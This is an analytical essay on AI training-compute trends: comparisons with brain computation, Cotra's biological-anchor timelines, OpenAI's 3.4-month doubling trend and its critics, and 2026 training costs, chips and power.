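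The 2026 contest adds some evidence about compute, because entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Frieder's system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four modest GPUs. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Frieder credits many separate choices in design and training, but the result is weak evidence that good design can replace scale, because the system runs on an open language model with 176 billion parameters that another organisation had already paid to train.

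Systems without a large pretrained model show how much such a model matters. Vakde (2026), in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It matched many far larger models on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of puzzles and the projects had different aims. Cheap methods built on human insight got surprisingly far on the older puzzles. But the systems that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 did so years after Chollet published his test, and Frieder's needed both careful design and a model that was very expensive to train.

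## The comparison with the human brain

In 2019 OpenAI compared neural networks with the human brain by size, a simpler measure than the learning efficiency Chollet used to compare machines with people. The Irish Times reported Brockman's hypothesis that training could turn a brain-sized network into an AGI. He said OpenAI was "five orders of magnitude" short of that size and hoped to get there within about five years.

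The comparison is attractive because the brain proves that a physical object of about its size can be generally intelligent. If size is the main limit on neural networks, a developer can use the brain as a target and estimate how much larger the networks need to be. The comparison was the main support for the fourth step of the OpenAI argument, that growing compute puts AGI within reach.

### Parameters and synapses

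Brockman did not explain how he had counted. He was probably comparing a network's parameters with the brain's synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, according to The New Yorker, so a network five orders of magnitude larger would have

1.5 × 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters

Common estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so the claim is about right. Counting neurons gives a similar result. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that networks usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, but added that the two kinds were "not directly comparable". A fruit fly has roughly 100,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, a gap of almost six orders of magnitude.

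The report carried by The Irish Times described the gap as requiring a computer 100,000 times more powerful. That figure is too low for training. A network with 100,000 times as many parameters does roughly 100,000 times as much arithmetic on each piece of text, and it also needs more text. If the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the network, training takes 10¹⁰ times as much compute.

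A parameter is also a poor stand-in for a synapse. Simple models of the brain give each synapse a "weight", similar to a parameter, which is the expected effect of one incoming electrical spike on the receiving cell. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists what these models leave out. Synapses keep changing as the brain works, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Neurons adjust how they respond to their inputs, grow new connections and release chemicals that affect whole groups of cells. Some also exchange electrical signals directly. Nobody knows how much of this matters for thinking. A convolutional network also reuses one parameter at every position in a picture, where a brain would need many separate synapses.

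A count of a brain's connections explains little about how it produces behavior. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

### How many operations a second?

Researchers can compare computers with the brain without matching their parts, by estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) uses estimates collected by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The lowest, 3 × 10¹³, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The highest, 10²⁵, was for a simulation that tracks the chemistry inside the brain's cells. The median was 10¹⁸, which Carey matched to a simulation of each neuron's electrical behaviour.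 He explained it by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1.2 million operations a second each, but that gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷, about an eighth of the median, so even the median is imprecise.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude, partly because they measure different things. *On AI and Compute* (2019), a reply to Carey, objected that the higher estimates measure the computation needed to simulate a brain as a physical object, which may be far more than the brain's useful work requires. A weather model that followed every molecule of air would waste computation in the same way. Moravec had instead compared the retina with machine-vision programs that did a similar job, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. *On AI and Compute* preferred estimates of this kind, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶.

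Carlsmith's study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy is the most careful treatment of the question. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Using this method, he estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second at each synapse, and by 1 to 100 operations to model each spike, gives the same range.

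He also used physics to look for an upper limit on the brain's computing speed. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to do what the human brain does, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, so if he is right, ten of them, costing about $100,000, would have matched the brain's raw speed. They would not necessarily have matched its memory or how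 fast it moves data, and nobody had the right software to run on them.

### A childhood's worth of compute

In deep learning, training is how developers get the software, and training costs far more than running the result. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Carey therefore worked out how much computing a brain does while it grows up. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so at the median estimate

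10¹⁸ × 5.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days

He gave a second milestone because AI systems learn more slowly than people, and a third because a child does not start from nothing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A person would need nearly 300 years to play that many games at an hour each, so the second milestone is a brain running for 300 years. The third is a simulation of the whole evolution of nervous systems, with 10²⁵ neurons running for a billion years at between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations a second each.

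| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | 2 × 10²² |
| Childhood, median estimate | 7 million | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 years of Go, median estimate | 100 million | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Childhood, highest estimate | 7 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10³³ |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

AlphaGo Zero, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, had already passed the lowest of these. Carey expected the largest training runs to pass the median childhood figure within three and a half years if they kept growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. They took about twice as long. PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 0.5% of the median childhood figure. Public estimates put the largest runs of 2025, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, at around 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra was probably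 of the same order or somewhat larger, since 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The speed and duration are guesses.

Carey said that a system with a childhood's worth of compute should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can do if its learning algorithm used compute and data as efficiently as the brain's does, and if it had similar built-in knowledge and similar experience. He did not predict AGI at that level of compute, and current systems are very unlikely to meet those conditions. Language models read thousands of times more text than a person ever hears or reads, as the previous section showed.

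People also disagree about how much computing to count for built-in knowledge. A reader of *On AI and Compute* argued that a childhood corresponds only to AlphaZero's few days of practice, and that evolution corresponds to all the trial and error researchers put into designing such a system. Carey thought human designers could supply most of the algorithm with little computing, so the evolution milestone was far too high. He seems to be right, since researchers have made a lot of progress without anything close to 10⁴¹ operations. But the childhood figure leaves out the computing used in their experiments.

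If the brain estimate is right, reaching the milestone shows only that a shortage of compute no longer explains why a system falls short of an adult. With Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second instead of 10¹⁸, a childhood comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about half that many, and GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. Either Carlsmith's estimate is much too low or the methods of 2020 got far less out of each operation than a child's brain does.

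Missing the milestone would not have ruled out AGI either, because a better algorithm could need less compute than a brain. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth of the median childhood figure. This is a reason not to treat the childhood figure as a minimum.

### What a threshold argument needs

Ben Garfinkel, who like Carey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's figures on compute were a reason to think AGI was any closer. He argued that people already knew what AI systems could do, so if developers had used far more compute than assumed to get there, each unit of compute had produced less progress than assumed. Growth that fast was also harder to sustain. In other fields, such as drug development, observers treat soaring research costs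 as a bad sign.

He allowed one way round this, which was to argue that abilities arrive when compute crosses a threshold. Such an argument would have to do three things:

- estimate the minimum compute for a system that can do what the brain does, from evidence unrelated to how well compute has paid off so far;
- show that this much will become available before the growth in compute runs into its limits;
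- show that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large share of what people do.

Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three compelling at once. Even if someone managed it, OpenAI's data would affect only how soon the threshold was reached, perhaps in five years instead of ten.

*On AI and Compute* answered Garfinkel with a rough equation, capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, they must either lower their opinion of the algorithms, as Garfinkel did, or raise their opinion of what the systems can do. The author admitted that lowering their opinion of the algorithms was the natural default, but thought people's sense of AI's capability was vague enough to leave some room to raise it. The equation also helps with the threshold argument, because it shows that nobody can date AGI from the amount of compute without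 also knowing how good the algorithms are.

The second of Garfinkel's conditions has held up best, since the largest runs reached the median childhood figure before growth stopped. The first is still unmet. Carlsmith narrowed the range, but he found it much easier to argue that an amount would be enough than that it was strictly necessary. The third was always the weakest. Brockman's only evidence for it in 2019 was the record of past successes, and he told interviewers that same year that important ideas were missing.

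### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the missing knowledge with probabilities. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods, and then how soon better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make training it affordable.

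Cotra used six comparisons with biology for the first question. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the typical compute for each comparison and the weight she gave it.

| Comparison | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
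| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that all six were much too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is about a second. For one that learns to run research projects, it could be months, and judging each change would take proportionally more compute. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

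The second row is close to Brockman's hypothesis, in which developers take a network that does about as much computing as a brain and train it roughly as OpenAI trained GPT-2. Cotra estimates that this would take 10³² operations, several hundred million times what GPT-3 used in 2020, even though the brain-sized model would have only about a thousand times as many parameters.

Combining the two halves gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She now thought a model would be transformative if it could automate most AI research, which would then speed up everything else. Such a model would not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, so short horizons might be enough. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in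 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

Later data pointed to an even earlier date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) attributes this mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better algorithms made training about 30% more efficient each year, but the rate turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, lowered its rate to be cautious, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With a few smaller errors in the same direction, her model projected that effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times.

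Alexander describes the distance to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, that takes

12 ÷ log₁₀ g years

or about 22 years at 3.6 and 12 years at 10.7. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into it in 2025, the answer became 2030.

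This result partly supports Cotra's method, because correcting a couple of inputs produces a date that many forecasters now find plausible, but it does little to confirm the biological comparisons. Alexander reports that using only the comparison to a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date, and he can't tell whether the average came out well through skill or luck. The horizons also now look wrong. AI models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which falls within the fourth row of the table. Even if efficiency tripled every year for six years, multiplying the largest runs by about 700, they would come to less than 10³⁰ operations in 2020 terms, tens of thousands of times below Cotra's figure for that row.

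Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It begins with an imaginary conversation set in 1988 with Moravec, whose book of that year projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that knowing the brain's computing power helps very little in predicting when people will build AGI. Researchers would probably find a new kind of method, and the computation needed with 2020 methods would then be irrelevant. Defenders of Cotra's model replied that it was meant to give a rough latest date, since somebody might sooner find a method that needed less computation. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how to build AI could also push the computation needed far above any biological figure, so the estimate wasn't a dependable latest date either. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

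Yudkowsky was right about the dates, though Alexander points out that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Progress came from the existing approach, which improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Alexander treats the models of 2024 that reason before answering as a minor kink in the trend. That seems too dismissive, given how much they raised scores on Chollet's first test, but they were still large language models. Yudkowsky's more lasting point is that the biological numbers had very little effect on the forecast date, which depended mostly on how fast effective compute was growing. Researchers can measure that growth without knowing anything about brains.

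### What became of the brain-sized model

The five-year deadline, counted from the Microsoft deal, passed in July 2024. GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, so OpenAI covered two of the five orders of magnitude in about a year. Growth in size then slowed, as developers found that they had been training their networks on too little data and put more of their compute into longer training. No developer has announced a finished language model with 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters, either by the deadline or since.

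So OpenAI never tested the hypothesis in the form Brockman gave it. If he was right in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, it probably did so with a network much smaller than the brain, although the company has not published Astra's parameter count. In that case the target was too high, or size was the wrong thing to target. One reader of Cotra's update suggested that evolution had to make brains large because they can't get much more experience without a longer life, whereas a developer can collect more data and so use a smaller network. Another reader objected that a larger network learns more from the same new experience, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Both points can be true, and together they make size a poor measure of how close a system is to AGI.

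Brockman now makes a different argument. In The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI*, he bases his confidence on the GPT line of models. He concedes that OpenAI might be missing something by giving less attention to models that learn from video, but says, "You have to make a bet." The article also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who still thinks language models will not lead to human-like intelligence.

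The five-year hope failed as a forecast. It was more useful as a reason to invest, because it suggested that AGI might be a few large steps away when many researchers assumed it was much more distant, and the systems built since have made that look right. But an investor in 2019 could not have used the brain comparison to work out how many of those steps depended on compute. Estimates at the time for the compute a brain uses during childhood ranged from an amount DeepMind had already used to one that no government could afford.

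## Measurements of how fast training compute grew

Researchers can count the operations in a training run directly, unlike those in a brain. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published such a count in *AI and Compute*. OpenAI took the 3.4-month doubling time it relied on in 2019 from this analysis, and Brockman used the trend to argue that AGI in the near future was plausible.

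### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI measured the compute used to train each of the fifteen systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. It chose the compute in a single training run because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. A company's total computing capacity would have been a poor substitute, since researchers often couldn't use most of it on one model.

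Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described its network fully, they counted the arithmetic operations. If it gave only the hardware and the training time, they calculated from those, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet the two results, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, differ by about 7%. Other results differ more. For a Google experiment that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, the counting method gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31. For Google's translation system, they had to guess how much extra data the finished product had used, and they multiplied by about 32 to allow for it. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three and checked most of the figures with the researchers who had built the systems.

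Errors of that size matter little over such a wide range. From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the compute in the largest runs rose about 300,000 times, and

log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18 doublings

Eighteen doublings in slightly more than five years is one doubling every 3.4 months. A threefold error in the compute estimate at either end of that period would add or remove fewer than two doublings. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given fewer than three doublings in the same time.

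Better chips explain only part of the rise. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It described four periods. Before 2012, few AI researchers used GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used between one and eight, for at most 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and reached 10 petaflop/s-days, but then each extra chip began to help less, because a program can usefully divide the training examples only so finely. In 2016 and 2017, researchers raised that limit by training on much larger batches, testing many network designs at the same time, and having a program improve by playing games against itself on many chips. Google also built chips specially for neural networks.

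Some of the growth in compute resulted from better algorithms. Even with a billion dollars, a company in 2014 could not have done AlphaGo Zero's training run, because nobody knew how to use that many chips effectively on one problem.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The older estimates are reliable only to the nearest factor of ten, but they show no clear sign of the booms and busts in AI funding. Researchers before 2012 seem to have spent fairly steady amounts on computers that kept getting cheaper, and spending began to rise after 2012.

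All these figures measure the compute used in training, so they would rise just as steeply if the extra compute had achieved nothing. OpenAI also chose the runs partly for their size, and its appendix lists several influential results that took very little compute, including the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Garfinkel added that the data cover only the best-funded projects. He wrote that they are relatively uninformative about the future if progress depends on how much compute an ordinary talented researcher can get.

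### What each doubling bought

Simple arithmetic shows the strength of Garfinkel's main argument, that compute had bought less progress than people assumed. Let G be the progress AI made between 2012 and 2017, on any scale. A person who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have credited G to three doublings. The true number was 18, so each doubling had bought

(G ÷ 18) ÷ (G ÷ 3) = 1/6

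of what this person believed. As long as compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, progress would continue at the old pace. If growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law, progress would drop to a sixth of that pace. The calculation assumes that compute caused all the progress and that every doubling was worth the same. If better algorithms did part of the work, each doubling bought even less, but progress would also slow down less when the growth in compute did.

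The best reply is that the total amount of compute may matter more than the gain from each doubling. *On AI and Compute* suggests that AI systems might have more compute than the brain by the time growth stops. If they did, it would hardly matter how little each doubling had improved them. Because this argument depends on passing the brain's level of compute, the wide range of estimates for that level weakens it.

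A reader then asked whether the author would accept Garfinkel's argument if somebody found a reliable measure of how far AI was from human level. The author said yes, provided people had already known where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was moving. The real disagreement was therefore about how well people could measure G. The author thought people were judging it by how impressive the latest papers seemed.

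Neither of them made the economic reply that a small gain per doubling need not put off an investor if doublings are cheap, as they were in 2018. Ten more doublings would have raised the cost of a $10 million project to about $10 billion at constant prices. A large technology company with a good reason could pay that once, but after another four or five doublings no company could pay.

### The objection from cost

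Carey worked out an answer in July 2018. Compute was growing tenfold about every 0.97 years, while the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the growth in cost, in factors of ten a year:

1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95, or 1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78

The cost of the largest project was therefore rising tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 because of a small error that hardly affects his conclusion. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to the final run. Amazon and Google each had a research budget of around $20 billion a year, which he took as the most a company could spend on one project. The trend would reach that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government that spent 1% of US output, as the United States had on the Manhattan Project, could sustain the trend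 for five or six years. If new chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend might last ten years. For it to continue much longer, the whole economy would have to grow tenfold a year.

Carey said these were upper limits and that the trend could end sooner. Brockman had told Congress that he expected it to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology, which Carey called "a bold prediction".

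Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, thought the limit was much closer. In July 2019, the month of the Microsoft deal, he said in a talk reported by VentureBeat that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night, and that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. In December he told Will Knight of Wired that a top experiment might cost seven figures, "but it's not going to go to nine or ten figures". He also told Knight that larger deep-learning systems behaved better and could solve a broader range of tasks. His only objection to scaling was that the money would run out, so researchers would have to get more from the compute they had.

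Other critics focused on energy use. In June 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the carbon emissions from training language systems. Their estimate for an automated search that trained many versions of one network was more than five cars emit in their lifetimes. A single ordinary run emitted far less, but VentureBeat wrote that a system like GPT-2 could emit that much. Roy Schwartz and colleagues, in *Green AI* (2019), complained that the field rewarded accuracy regardless of the computation required, and asked researchers to report how much they had used. Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep learning's need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving, and that this made further progress less and less feasible.

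The most detailed version of the cost objection came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, started from the price of Google's cloud chips, about $450 for one petaflop/s-day at full speed. They then followed OpenAI's trend line forward from GPT-3:

| Date | Cost of the largest run, if the trend had continued |
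|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million |
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the US National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, as much as a year of the Apollo programme at today's scale |
| June 2026 | The entire output of the US economy |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved by less than a year. Chips would also have run short. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a training run on the trend line would have needed every one of those chips for three years.

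They thought a third obstacle, communication between chips, was arguably the main one. The largest models no longer fit on a single processor. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, was spread over 280 GPUs, which had to keep passing results to one another. At a large enough scale, chips spend much of their time waiting for these results, and some experts doubted that engineers could spread this kind of network over many more chips than they were already using.

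Lohn and Musser were less worried about energy. They cited an estimate that training GPT-3 had released 552 tons of carbon dioxide, equal to 460 passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. Even in 2020, about six times that many people flew between the two cities every day. Electricity use was then a good reason to report the resources used to produce a result and to value efficient methods, but it did not limit the size of a training run.

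Lohn and Musser concluded that AI research would have to turn partly away from "more compute", and that governments should put more effort into training researchers. Compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, since no training run can cost more than the economy produces. But their calculation doesn't show whether compute would then stop growing or, for example, keep growing at half the speed for another decade.

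### Which forecasts held up

Growth fell below the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the three years to 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three. Between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in the spring of 2020, a doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the compute used in the largest run by about 550. By Lyzhov's estimate, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. To return to the trend in 2021, OpenAI would have needed a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

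Lohn and Musser describe the same facts differently. They say that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, which fell only about 5.5 times below their trend line. The accounts differ because of AlphaGo Zero, on which DeepMind had spent far more than the general trend would suggest. Lohn and Musser's line is fitted to all the systems, and in October 2017 it passes about 50 times below AlphaGo Zero. Growth stopped for nearly three years if it is measured from AlphaGo Zero's record, but GPT-3 was only a few months late relative to the fitted line. An honest observer could have read the data either way, because the original set had only 15 systems and ended with an exceptional one.

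In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems from seven decades. For the years OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. But they thought OpenAI's trend probably mixed two groups of systems. The training compute of most systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. Around the end of 2015, a few large companies began to train systems, including AlphaGo, that used at least a hundred times as much compute, and the compute of these larger systems then doubled only about every ten months. Drawing one line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the larger ones of 2017 makes the jump between the groups look like steady growth, but companies can't keep increasing their AI spending a hundredfold every few years.

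Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the groups were distinct. The large group had only 16 systems, which they had chosen by eye before finding a statistical rule for the group. Their caution was justified, because growth soon sped up again. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates last updated in November 2026, the compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with the 2.3-fold a year implied by the ten-month doubling.

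| Source | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | Headline results | About 2 years |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | Largest well-known runs | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2021 | Largest runs | More than 3 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Ordinary systems | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale systems | 9.9 months |
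| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Leading language models | 5.2 months |

Counting only record-setting training runs gives a slower growth rate than Epoch AI's. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the record doubled fewer than 12 times in almost eight years, or about once every eight months.

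Brockman's forecast to Congress was badly wrong if he meant that the pace would hold. Five more years at that pace would have made the largest training run about 200,000 times as big. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future of training compute. AlphaGo Zero used about 1/120 as many. The critics who said that compute couldn't keep growing tenfold a year were right, and growth slowed even sooner than Carey's limits required.

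They were wrong about what the slowdown would mean. Training costs reached Pesenti's nine figures within four years. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI* estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to $10 million to train and, based on conversations with experts, that the largest runs of 2023 cost $100 million or more. Developers also overcame the communication problem. GPT-4's training used about 24,000 chips, five times as many as Megatron-Turing's, and the largest runs of 2024 used about 100,000 more powerful ones. Lohn and Musser had calculated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and $200 million, and they doubted that anyone would keep scaling at the old rate to build one. OpenAI was training GPT-4 with about half that much compute in the year Lohn and Musser published.

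Later events also counted against the pessimistic reading of OpenAI's data. Since 2017 the compute in the largest known run has doubled less than half as often as before. By Garfinkel's arithmetic, AI should have progressed at less than half its former pace, yet in those years AI systems went from winning at Go to writing software and proving theorems. He could have been right about how little each doubling improved AI before 2017 and still have misjudged the future, either because later doublings helped more or because better algorithms made up the difference. His premise that people could easily see how far AI had come now looks doubtful too, since so few people expected what the next few doublings would do.

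### What the largest runs cost now

Companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. It also estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.49 each year since 2023. Together, these figures imply that compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 each year (3.5 × 1.49), which is close to the measured growth. Starting from $100 million in 2023, cost growth of 3.5 times a year would bring the cost of a training run to about $4 billion in 2026.

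An estimate from hardware comes out lower. Assume again that GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips ran for 90 days, and that each cost $3 an hour to rent, which is also a guess. The bill was then

100,000 × 90 × 24 × $3 ≈ $650 million

This leaves out failed attempts, earlier experiments and salaries. The largest runs of 2026 thus probably cost between several hundred million dollars and a few billion, the range that Pesenti said nobody could afford. That is still well below Carey's limit of $20 billion for a private company. If the cost grew 3.5 times a year from $100 million, the largest run would reach that limit in 2027 and his limit for governments in 2029, about five years later than he calculated.

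Carey's limit for companies is also already out of date because he treated research budgets as fixed, and did not consider that AI products might earn enough to pay for far larger ones. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That covers everything the company does, including running its models for customers, so it isn't the cost of a training run. But Anthropic now spends as much on computing every six months as Amazon or Google spent on all research in a full year at the time Carey wrote.

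Estimates of training compute have become less reliable as the amounts have grown. In 2018 OpenAI could take most of its data from published papers, but developers have since stopped giving such details. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said that people often overestimate the compute used to train its models, as the Chinese news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models of that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to a discussion that backslashN (2026) started soon afterwards in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reader there pointed out that the company's largest models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

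McCandlish's disclosure makes Epoch AI's growth rate somewhat less reliable, since that rate depends on outside estimates for several companies. It casts more doubt on OpenAI's 2018 reason for measuring single runs, which was that their compute would be the best guide to how powerful the leading models are. A model trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute can now be among the best in the world. The largest training run still shows how much compute companies are able and willing to pay for, but it is no longer a good guide to what AI systems can do.

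### Power, chips and money in 2026

Electricity has become a constraint since Lohn and Musser wrote. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use, and that a site of this size takes around two years to build. A company therefore has to commit the money long before it knows how good or profitable the models it trains there will be. So far companies have been willing to do this. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Meta, formerly Facebook, is building one more than twice as large, far more than its head of AI thought affordable in 2019.

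The supply of chips is growing fast, but more slowly than training compute. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new chips will roughly double each year.

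For a few years, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the chip industry increases production, by taking a larger share of the chips it makes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. OpenAI's largest training run used a little over 100,000 chips, while in the third quarter of 2026 the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed processors equivalent to two million H100s. After those few years, Epoch AI expects the developers' growth to depend much more directly on total chip production.

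AI companies also have to divide their chips between training and serving customers. In 2018 OpenAI noted that most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so companies could switch some of those chips to training. By May 2026 Epoch AI had found that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Companies that use chips for training now give up revenue from customers who are waiting to use their models.

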